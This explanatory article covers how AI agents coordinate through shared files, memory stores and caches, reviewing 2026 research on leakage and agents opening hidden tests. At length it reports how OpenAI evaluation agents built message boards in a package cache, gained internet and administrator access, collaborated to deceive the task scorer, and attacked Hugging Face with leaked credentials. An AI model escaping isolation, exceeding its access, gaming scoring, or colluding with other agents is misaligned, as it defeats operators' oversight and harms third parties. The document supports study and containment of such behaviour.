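# Unauthorised collaboration between AI agents through shared files and stored state, and how to contain it and recover

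## Agents, shared state and permission to act

Unauthorised collaboration between AI agents occurs when agents use one another's information, outputs, tools or credentials beyond what the people in charge of them have permitted. They can do this without a messaging system. If two agents can open the same folder, one can find and act on what the other left there, even if their operators meant them to work separately. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites a large case from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. But operators also connect agents on purpose, and cutting every connection would prevent much of the useful work that groups of agents can do.

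### What an agent is, and what outlasts it

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file or running code. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent's task and decides what the agent may do.

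A run is one execution of one agent on one task. Each run has its own context, the text the model uses to choose its next step, which consists of its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Context size is limited. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a memory store at the outset because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two runs have separate contexts even when they use the same model, so anything one run has read or worked out can reach the other only through something outside both contexts.

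A run usually also has its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the agent can execute code and edit files without reaching the rest of the operator's systems. To use anything outside the sandbox, the agent generally needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, which shows another system that its holder is allowed access. That system usually checks only the credential, not the task it is being used for. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, on the company's hosted agent service, describes an early design in which the code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials. An attacker who got instructions into the text Claude was reading only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens to where the sandbox could not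 reach them. Many are now kept in a vault, and a separate program fetches them when Claude calls an outside service.

In the simplest arrangement, everything in an agent's context disappears when the run ends. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, observe that this makes safety comparatively easy to reason about. On their account, such an agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the operator has authorised the current tool calls, and its past is irrelevant. Safety is harder to reason about when an agent has persistent state, which is stored information that outlives the run that wrote it. This includes saved memories, but Ding and colleagues also count lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, credentials, audit records and the triggers that start an agent working unasked.

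Shared state is anything that one run can write and another can read, including files, memory stores, caches, logs and even directory names. (Any agent that can list the folders can read the message in a folder name like "March figures wrong" without opening the folder.) State can be shared, persistent or both. A log that agents write and only the operator can read is persistent but not shared between agents. A scratch file that is deleted when its writer finishes is not persistent, but it is shared if another run can read it before then. A note that an agent saves for its own next run is both, because the next run is a separate run with its own context. If other agents can open the note, the agent has also written to them, whatever it intended. An artefact is any particular stored output, such as one version of a file.

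### Messages and traces

A direct message goes from a sender to a recipient, whereas a shared file may be read by anyone who can open it. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) includes this difference in its method for recording how teams of coding agents work together. It represents each run of a team as a network in which both agents and files are points. A message is a line from one agent to another, while a file has a line from its writer and a line to each reader. Recording writes and reads separately is useful because a file persists, many agents can read it in any order and after any delay, and it can cross boundaries between processes and between credentials that a message held in working memory cannot.

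Biologists call coordination through traces in the surroundings "stigmergy". The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959, from the Greek for sting and for work, to explain how termites rebuild their nests. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, describes the puzzle he was addressing, which was how a colony's building could look so organised when each insect appeared to work as if it were alone. Some researchers had treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, while others thought the organisation was only the observer's impression. Grassé argued that the organisation came from the nest itself. "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it," he wrote, in the translation on Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*. A certain arrangement of material prompts a termite to add to it, and the addition creates a new arrangement,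 which may prompt a different action from the same termite or any other.

An experiment on a solitary wasp, which Theraulaz and Bonabeau also recount, shows that a builder can respond to a trace without knowing its origin. The wasp builds a mud funnel above its nest in five stages, and each completed stage is the stimulus for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the third stage. The hole was equivalent to the stimulus that normally starts a funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first.

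Francis Heylighen later described the idea in general terms. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists his four components: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace that an action leaves, and a rule linking traces to later actions. The medium can be a termite mound, a software repository or a wiki page. According to Heylighen's abstract, which appears on the P2P Foundation's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism*, the process requires no planning or communication, and the participants need not be present at the same time or know about each other. Two agents may therefore still coordinate this way if an operator runs them on different days and tells neither about the other.

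Language-model agents can meet all four of Heylighen's conditions with very simple tools. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a small store for intermediate results. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. In one trial, two agents each had to add up the digits of a different number, and the correct answer for both was the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. The first saved its sum, 34, and the second saved 39. They exchanged no messages, but each listed the store again, saw an entry it had not made, read it, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

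The comparison with insects is limited because termites respond to the shape of a heap, whereas a language model can read what another agent has written, including its reasons, instructions and requests for an answer. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs an episode of unintended coordination between agents on a third party's wiki, therefore places the wiki in a wider category of objects in the environment that mediate between agents capable of deliberation. It also notes that human software developers have coordinated through shared written artefacts for decades. *CodeCRDT* (2025) names two precedents in computing: Linda, a 1980s system in which separate programs coordinated through one shared memory, and the "blackboard" of the Hearsay-II system, which held the common state of a problem while different components worked on it.

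### Why operators share state on purpose

The most obvious reason to use several agents is to divide a large job. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent breaks a question into parts and creates subagents that pursue them at the same time, each with its own context. The company reported that a version with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on its internal test of research tasks. This is the developer's own figure for models of mid-2025. Such systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. The lead agent had to divide the work explicitly. When it gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

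Agents that divide a job must pass results to one another. For some kinds of output, such as code and reports, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work in an external store and give the lead agent only a reference to it. Details are lost if every result goes through the lead agent's summary, and copying long outputs between contexts uses tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same recommendation and list source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first things lost in repeated summarising. A file preserves these details as long as nobody edits it.

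*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an experiment in which 16 agents coordinated only through shared files. Their task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment much like a sandbox, on its own copy of one code repository. No agent was in charge, and Carlini had built no other means of communication. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a folder of current tasks. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. This was stigmergy by design, with the repository as the medium. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code that could build the kernel, or core, of the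 Linux operating system. The method worked less well when the work was hard to divide. When the agents first tried to compile the kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, until Carlini redesigned the test so that they could work on different files.

Operators also need persistent state to resume interrupted work. Carlini's agents began each session in a fresh container with no context, so he told them to keep progress files up to date for the next session. Anthropic's hosted service stores a complete log of each session outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and continue from the last event. The log holds more than the model's context, and the harness selects which parts the model sees.

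All of these uses depend on stored information still having an effect later, but that lasting effect also causes problems. Ding and colleagues give the examples of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more readily, and a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Across the 435 works they classified, they found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

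### Access and task authority

Suppose an operator asks an agent to correct the spelling in chapter 3 of a manual, and gives it a credential that can edit or delete any chapter. The agent's access is what the system lets it do, which here covers the whole manual. Its task authority is what the operator has permitted it to do for this task, which is to correct the spelling in one chapter. A scope is a written, enforceable list of actions and targets that expresses task authority. Here it might be a single line allowing edits to the file that holds chapter 3. Because that rule only limits which file the agent can edit, the agent could still rewrite the chapter's argument.

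### Two tasks on one workspace

The running example is a small invented company that operates four agents. The agents work on two tasks in one shared workspace, which has five folders. Agents A1 and A2 prepare the quarterly sales report. A1 assembles and checks the figures, and A2 writes the text from them. Agents B1 and B2 audit supplier invoices. B1 compares each invoice with what the company ordered, and B2 investigates the discrepancies and writes up the findings.

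| Folder | What it holds | Sales report (A1, A2) | Invoice audit (B1, B2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sales-records` | orders from customers, and refunds | needs to read | no need |
| `sales-report` | figures, notes and drafts of the report | needs to read and write | no need |
| `invoices` | bills from suppliers | no need | needs to read |
| `purchase-orders` | what the company agreed to buy, and at what price | no need | needs to read |
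| `audit` | lists of discrepancies, notes and findings | no need | needs to read and write |

The company wants the agents within each task to collaborate. A2 needs A1's figures to write the report, and B2 needs B1's list, so the permitted handoffs take place in `sales-report` and `audit`. The company wants the two tasks to stay separate, and neither needs the other's folders. But the storage system lets all four agents read everything, because whoever set up the workspace applied one setting to all five folders.

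Suppose A2 is trying to explain a fall in profit. It lists the files in the workspace and finds B1's notes on suppliers who may have overcharged. The notes are relevant and A2 can open them, but they are unfinished and B1 wrote them for B2. If A2 puts them into the report, the company may not find out until A1 has revised its figures to match and the report has gone to the directors. The company must then decide which uses of another agent's work count as unauthorised, how to stop them while permitted work continues, and what to check or restore before the agents resume.

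## How shared files connect agents that were meant to work apart

A2 opens B1's notes on suppliers without B1 having sent it anything. A2 could have found the same notes even if B1 had finished a week earlier, or if the two agents ran on different machines with different passwords. Files can connect agents when messages could not, and an operator who thinks of communication as messages can easily overlook the connection.

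### How a file differs from a message

A file stays until someone deletes it, whereas a message is lost with its reader's context unless someone keeps a copy. B1's notes therefore remain after its run ends, and A2 may read them long afterwards, when B1 can no longer correct them.

An agent that saves a file chooses where to put it, but the permissions on that location determine who can read it. B1 may not know that A1 and A2 can open the `audit` folder. If the company later gives a fifth agent access to the workspace, that agent can read everything B1 has saved there, even if the agent did not exist when B1 saved it.

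Shared files also let agents exchange information across boundaries that operators rely on to separate them. An operating system normally keeps the working memory of each process (a running program) private, so two agents in separate processes cannot read each other's contexts. They can still open the same file on a shared disk, each using its own credential. When B1 writes to the file and A2 reads it, the storage system receives two valid requests, so a search for stolen passwords would find nothing wrong.

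It is also harder to find out who received the information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studied seven routes by which information can leave an agent's private context. Only messages between agents and reads from shared memory left a record of who received the information. The other routes, including logs and saved artefacts, exposed it without identifying a recipient.

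### What different kinds of shared state can carry

A shared workspace can hold anything an agent can write, such as drafts, data and code. It may also hold files from the operator, including other agents' instructions or a list of which agent does which task. Agents can use the workspace to communicate when another channel is unavailable. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues used instructions to give agents harmful goals, which the agents could store for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the dedicated memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

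Memory stores usually hold shorter entries, such as facts, preferences and lessons from earlier tasks. Many search by meaning, so an agent that asks about late deliveries gets the entries closest to that subject. An agent has to choose to open a file, but searching a pooled memory store can put another agent's entry into its context even if it wasn't looking for that entry. Lin and colleagues report that *MemLeak*, by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. In tests with invented users, the researchers could block the leak by dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owned the results before the agent saw them.

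A memory can also reveal information that nobody explicitly wrote down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a whole research group. One scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the successful methods and settings in a "playbook" for everyone. The settings hint at the scientist's unpublished research. When a colleague asks what the group has been doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and disclose that research.

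Even a store with access rules may not apply them to every request. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service in which every entry has a defined audience. The service kept different customers' memories apart. But within one customer's account, it did not check whether an agent requesting an entry by its identifier belonged to that entry's audience. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

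Caches are a less obvious channel between agents because operators may think of them as part of the machinery. A cache keeps copies or intermediate results so that a system need not fetch or compute them again. OpenAI's agents used one as a message board. Some caches hold nothing a person could read. As a language model processes text, it computes numerical values for each token and stores them in a key-value cache to use in producing the next one. Some systems let agents pass these values to one another instead of text. *LCGuard* (2026) measures how much of an agent's sensitive input someone could recover from them. Lin and colleagues also describe a study by Zhu and colleagues in which a model sometimes made different decisions when it reused a cache than when it processed the same visible text afresh. The cache carried information from the context in which the system had built it.

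Other leftover data can reach the next user by accident. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that if a worker process does not clear its scratch-pad between sessions, text from one session can enter the next. Fragments of a customer's prompt can also remain in the memory of a graphics processor shared with other customers. The paper presents these as risks to monitor and suggests planting unique marker text in one customer's context and checking whether it appears in another's.

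Logs that other agents can open may contain more than an agent chose to share, because they often include its tool requests and visible reasoning. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of how agents handle private information, checked logs in 100 scenarios with each of five models. Private details appeared in the logs more often than in the agents' requests to outside tools. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 85% and 74% of scenarios.

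A file's name and other metadata, such as its size or when it was last changed, carry less information than its contents but can remain visible when the contents are hidden. On many systems, permission to list a folder is separate from permission to open the files in it. If the company locked B1's notes but left the listing open, A2 could still see a file called `supplier-12-overcharged`. Sometimes another agent only needs to know that a file exists, as with the task claims in Carlini's compiler project.

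### When files save work, and when they add to it

Destefanis and Aste used their networks of agents and files to measure how much teams rely on files. They recorded 1,902 runs, each a single attempt at a task by a whole team. Every agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had its own process and a tool for sending messages. Software logged every message and every read or write an agent made with its file tools, then built each run's network from the log.

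The researchers gave the teams two kinds of programming task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one function for processing orders into four parts, including the rules for valid orders and the rules for discounts. No agent in a team received the whole specification or knew who held the other parts. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation. Each agent knew its own steps and which step came immediately before them, so the agents had to agree on how their pieces would fit together.

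Teams had one, two, four or eight agents, with up to sixteen on a longer version of the chain. In some teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator. The researchers set one of three policies on files. Under the forbidden policy, the finished program was the only file the team could write. Under the allowed policy, the team could use files however it liked. Under the mandatory policy, agents could share information only through files. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked.

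On the distributed task, every agent needed information from all the others, so the number of messages rose sharply with team size. In one set of runs with files allowed, the average was 6.1 messages with two agents and 71.3 with eight. Files save tokens here because an agent can write something once instead of repeating it to each teammate. Requiring files instead of only allowing them cut the tokens that agents produced by about 25% in teams of four and 42% in teams of eight. For teams of eight, this lowered the cost of output tokens at list prices from roughly $4.30 to $2.50 a run. The researchers collected part of the data twice, and the saving at eight agents was 36% in one collection and 49% in the other.

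The same policy made the chained task about 17% more expensive with four agents and 10% more expensive with eight. These teams already passed their work through files, although they had been instructed to use messages, so the rule only produced extra files. With sixteen agents, the policy raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 a run and more than tripled the number of file reads. Every sixteen-agent run succeeded under both policies. In another variant, one agent's specification contained a constant that other agents needed. The researchers had predicted that agents would broadcast the value to the team, but the teams mostly wrote it into a file.

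Naming a coordinator did not route communication through that agent, and it did not reliably improve success. An operator who watches only the coordinator may therefore miss what the team is sharing. More communication also did not always produce agreement. On an eight-step chain with one agent per step, all ten runs failed because two neighbouring agents handled rounding differently, although the transcripts show that the teams had discussed rounding in every run.

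### What agents opened without being asked

The file logs also showed agents reading files outside their workspace, which the researchers had not set out to study. For each run, the hidden tests and a reference solution were in folders next to the team's workspace, and a file called the manifest listed their locations. Nothing stopped the agents from leaving their workspace. In one set of eight-agent runs on the distributed task, teams made an average of 38.8 file reads, only about fifteen of them in their own workspace.

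After finding this, Destefanis and Aste collected another 244 runs in what they called a sealed environment. They moved the real material elsewhere and left decoys with the same names as the tests and the agents' prompts, each containing only a marked placeholder. They also removed the directions to the tests and solution from the manifest. The table compares what agents opened in the two collections.

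| What an agent opened | Main collection (1,902 runs) | Sealed collection (244 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| hidden tests | 234 runs | 80% of runs (decoy) |
| reference solution | 77 runs | no figure |
| another agent's private prompt | 129 runs | 66% of runs (decoy) |
| shared message log | 52 runs | no figure |
| a different run's files | 18 runs | no figure |
| manifest | no figure | 61% of runs (edited copy) |

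Each agent's private prompt held its part of the specification. In the distributed task, agents were meant to ask each other for these parts, but an agent that opened another's prompt no longer needed to ask. The 18 runs in which agents reached a different run's files are closest to the situation in the invented company. These teams were meant to work separately, yet in 16 cases an agent found a finished solution left by another team. This was possible, even though the teams could not message each other, because the same file tools could reach their folders.

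The prompts neither asked the agents to read this material nor forbade it. The only stated rule about files covered which ones a team could create, and the agents openly reported what they found. Reading that nobody has forbidden may still be unauthorised, depending on what the operator permitted for the task. The counts show that agents will use access that the operator left open by mistake.

The sealed figures are much higher than in the main collection, where agents opened the hidden tests in about 12% of runs. But all the sealed runs used teams of eight on the distributed task, and the behaviour had been most common in teams of that size. A run also counts if only one of its eight agents opens the file, so the 80% figure is the share of runs, not of agents.

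Destefanis and Aste interpret the results as an unprompted tendency to seek out grading material. But programmers usually read a project's tests to learn what the code should do, and some of the agents' behaviour may have the same purpose, with no attempt to cheat. A count of opened files doesn't show which motive an agent had. With either motive, an agent can expose the same files, which matters to an operator who wants to keep work apart.

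The true number of reads may be higher, because agents could also open files through shell commands, and the researchers' software did not log those reads. For the same reason, the sealed environment could detect attempts but did not physically confine the agents. The rates may also differ elsewhere, since the study used one model on artificial tasks. Even repeated runs of the same set-up could differ greatly. In one case, the average number of messages was 31.4 in the first collection and 2.0 in the second. The finding that files replace messages is better supported, because it reappeared in the sealed runs, where mandatory files cut the average from 134 messages to 26 on the version of the task that gave two agents conflicting rules.

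### Private information in shared memory

The tasks in that study were synthetic, so agents could open one another's files without exposing anyone's personal data. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested what happens when the information is sensitive. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as booking a follow-up appointment for a patient. A typical scenario included 29 private fields, but the task needed only three. One agent coordinated the work and another carried it out. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in the agents' messages, their shared memory or the final answer.

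Researchers tested five models, all released in 2024, and collected 4,979 usable records. Private fields leaked into shared memory in 46.7% of the records, into messages in 68.8% and into final answers in 27.2%. In 41.7% of the records, private fields leaked into messages or memory but not into the final answer, so checking only the final answers would have missed those leaks. A filter on final answers removed 98% of the leaks there but had no effect on leaks into messages or memory.

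Shared memory leaked at almost the same rate in scenarios without an attacker (46.4%) as it did overall. The paper is less clear about messages. A smaller test of four software frameworks, also without attackers, found leaks in 28% to 35% of cases. The paper attributes the higher rate in its main test to attacks, but the rate for messages in that test's attack-free scenarios was 69.3%, so attacks cannot explain the difference. The choice of scenarios or software may matter more.

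The memory figure counts private information that an agent put into shared memory, whether or not another agent later used it. Every record with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final answer. Removing shared memory would therefore have closed one route, but every leaking record would still have had a leak.

Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of these scenarios and varied how many agents took part and who could talk to whom. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. The original two-agent setup had no added agents to leak to. With seven agents in a hierarchy, private information reached an added agent that had no permission to have it in 49.9% to 52.2% of scenarios. With one coordinator and six workers, this happened in 34.4% to 38.6%. These runs all used Qwen3-32B, but the effect also appeared with other models and in a second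 software framework.

Most of this spread happened through messages, so it is only indirect evidence about files. A separate analysis of longer exchanges found that requests to tools and writes to memory disclosed fewer private values than the agents' messages, answers, logs and artefacts did. However, a check of communication alone would miss disclosures through these separate routes. Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked 172,949 pairs for cases in which two agents could combine what each had seen to work out a private value that neither had seen. They confirmed none, and information in these tests spread because an agent stated it outright.

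Security guidance may not help operators much with this. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale. They had expected an average of at least 2 for data leakage, but the frameworks averaged 1.34. The scores are only a rough indication, because a generative model drafted the list of threats used for the scoring.

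Operators also have a reason to tolerate some of the risk. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared agents with and without persistent memory, though the agents did not share their memories. Memory increased leakage in all three storage formats and with both models tested, but it also made the agents more helpful and coherent. The increase in leakage was smallest when the agent saw only the stored summaries most similar to the current conversation turn.

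## The message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

Destefanis and Aste studied teams of at most sixteen agents and set up a workspace for each team. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own message boards, some on a service that the company had given them for another purpose and others on third-party websites. About 1,200 agents used the largest board.

### From a stray file to a message board

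OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated containers, many of which have no internet access. Agents still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, inside its research network. Many runs used the same copy and credentials.

During a training run on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to get Artifactory to reach the internet on its behalf. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally left a file on Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory asking anyone who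 found the note to upload the file.

The next day, other agents that were probing Artifactory began finding notes like this one. They added their own requests and passed information to one another, and over time the notes became a message board. The agents could build it without exploiting any vulnerability, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them write files that other agents could read. Their access was wider than their tasks required, like A2's in the invented company.

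Agents soon used the board for more than missing files. By 26 May they had gained internet access through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information they had exchanged on the board. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of Artifactory. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later read the transcript of the first agent believed to have done so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that this agent came across agents on different tasks leaving notes in the descriptive fields attached to stored items. On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

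The account of the first board comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR did not investigate the events of May, but several OpenAI researchers told its staff that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month.

### The board of 8 July

The new evaluations used ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task specifies a vulnerability in some software, which the agent must exploit to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, and it describes the channels they later used as unauthorised.

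On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, discovered that it could create directories in part of Artifactory's cache. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible. It had already seen other agents' package requests in the same cache, so it asked those agents for help by creating a directory named `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The prefix "zz" became standard on the board. METR believes agents adopted it because their usual tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order, which put names beginning with "zz" first.

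Other agents that listed the cache saw the directory names and worked out how to add their own. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The files took up most of the space, because a directory name is short and an agent had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of names. The board occupied about 1.2 million entries.

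PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a different board on Artifactory about five hours earlier. Agents had therefore found at least two ways to communicate within a day or so of the restart. They may not have found them independently, because OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the earlier board existed. That model powered about 95% of the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

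The 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched. METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board, so its findings about cooperation describe agents that had already found the board. These findings can't show how many other agents saw the messages and ignored them, or how many never looked.

In the first hours, agents mostly helped one another look for valid solutions, which was already more cooperation than OpenAI had permitted. Questions and requests were common on the first evening. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the program that scored the tasks. Over the whole period, METR's software classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and 6,700 as results.

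This change was based on a mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. The agents spent days trying to get around this check. METR believes that OpenAI had not implemented it, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

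### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself, with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the new agent as an encoded file, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It set other agents to work on three broad approaches: replacing the target software with an exploitable version, altering the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the scoring.

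METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. In nine of 30 transcripts that METR picked at random, an agent received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Because most assignments came from elsewhere, an operator who watched only the coordinator would have missed much of the activity, as with Destefanis and Aste's teams.

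As the board grew, agents needed ways to find messages and avoid interfering with one another. METR counted how often they used several conventions up to 13 July. A message can appear in more than one row.

| Convention | What it was for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| messages addressed to a named agent | getting a reply from a particular agent | 24,778 |
| mailboxes | collecting messages for one agent or topic in their own directory | 19,504 |
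| shared files | passing on notes, data and code | 5,161 |
| coordination messages | arranging who would do what | 3,810 |
| signed messages | proving which agent had written a message | 429 |

The mailboxes show how such a convention could spread. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, probably unaware of the first, made its own to avoid searching an overcrowded list. Later, another agent looked inside an existing mailbox and copied the idea, and its own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

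Agents managed shared equipment with words such as HOLD, to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO, to block a proposal. They also named an "owner" for some items. One team kept a modified target file in the cache, and only its owner was supposed to write to the file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not answer, a teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown for objections, and restored the file when none came. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and promised not to overwrite the replacement.

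A veto could also restrain an agent. During the search for data, one agent found that it could use someone else's email credentials to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the board, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent accepted the veto. This prevented the email but not the much larger misconduct around it, since both agents were working from a computing environment that the agents had broken into.

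At other times the norms gave little protection. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and treated the silence as permission. Another issued a HOLD on a repository, but someone changed it anyway, and the agent tried to restore the original before a scheduled job ran the wrong code. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them posted a key. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but only if the reader checked it. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

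### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

An agent normally cannot learn how the scorer treats its answer, because its run ends when it submits. One agent suggested getting around this by leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer started. An agent that did this would gain nothing, and a fault in the program could spoil its submission. The agent that proposed the idea prepared such a program, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

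The coordinator revived the project the next day. It appointed agents to look for volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. After many failures, one volunteer succeeded with help from at least half a dozen others, and its program sent back the beginning of the command that launched the scorer.

Other experiments could ruin a task. Some agents tried to shut down their target software, hoping the system would replace it with the modified version in the cache. If it did not, the agent had almost no chance of finishing. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to run such a test, then asked for two more hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". The pressured agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but METR is not certain that it ran the test.

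In an earlier case, an agent agreed to try to force its container to restart, and other agents waited for it to report back. After ten minutes without a report, they warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. The first agent's transcript ends just after it tried.

Many of these volunteers seemed to be giving up little, since they were short of budget or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. Those who expected rejection were wrong, because a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Others on the board shared this mistake and repeated it, so some agents gave up tasks they could have been credited with.

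### What the group achieved, and what it did not

METR thinks the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have achieved alone. For many of the impossible targets, agents built modified versions that could be exploited as the tasks required, and they seem to have placed these in the cache. They also gained wider internet access, maintained tools for one another and, on 13 July, obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory.

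The case that groups had an advantage over single agents is strongest for the experiments on scoring. An agent whose run has ended can't read the result of its own test, so another agent has to read it. The advantage is less certain for the other results, because METR did not give the same problems to single agents. METR also notes that some of the coordination may have distracted agents instead of helping them.

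The group also failed at its main aim. By 13 July it had found no general way to deceive the scorer, and it never got Artifactory to supply a modified target in place of the real one. Agents put a lot of work into predicting when their containers would restart, and one built a system that automatically reported restarts to the board, but most of their predictions were wrong. One mistaken theory led an agent to call for preparations, and another persuaded agents to hurry their experiments ahead of a wave of restarts that did not come.

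A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The agents might have got further with more time.

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. METR saw no sign that they had learned anything useful about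 the scorer.

### How METR investigated the July board

Most of what outsiders know about the July board comes from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days working at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had small gaps, and agents also exchanged some material elsewhere.

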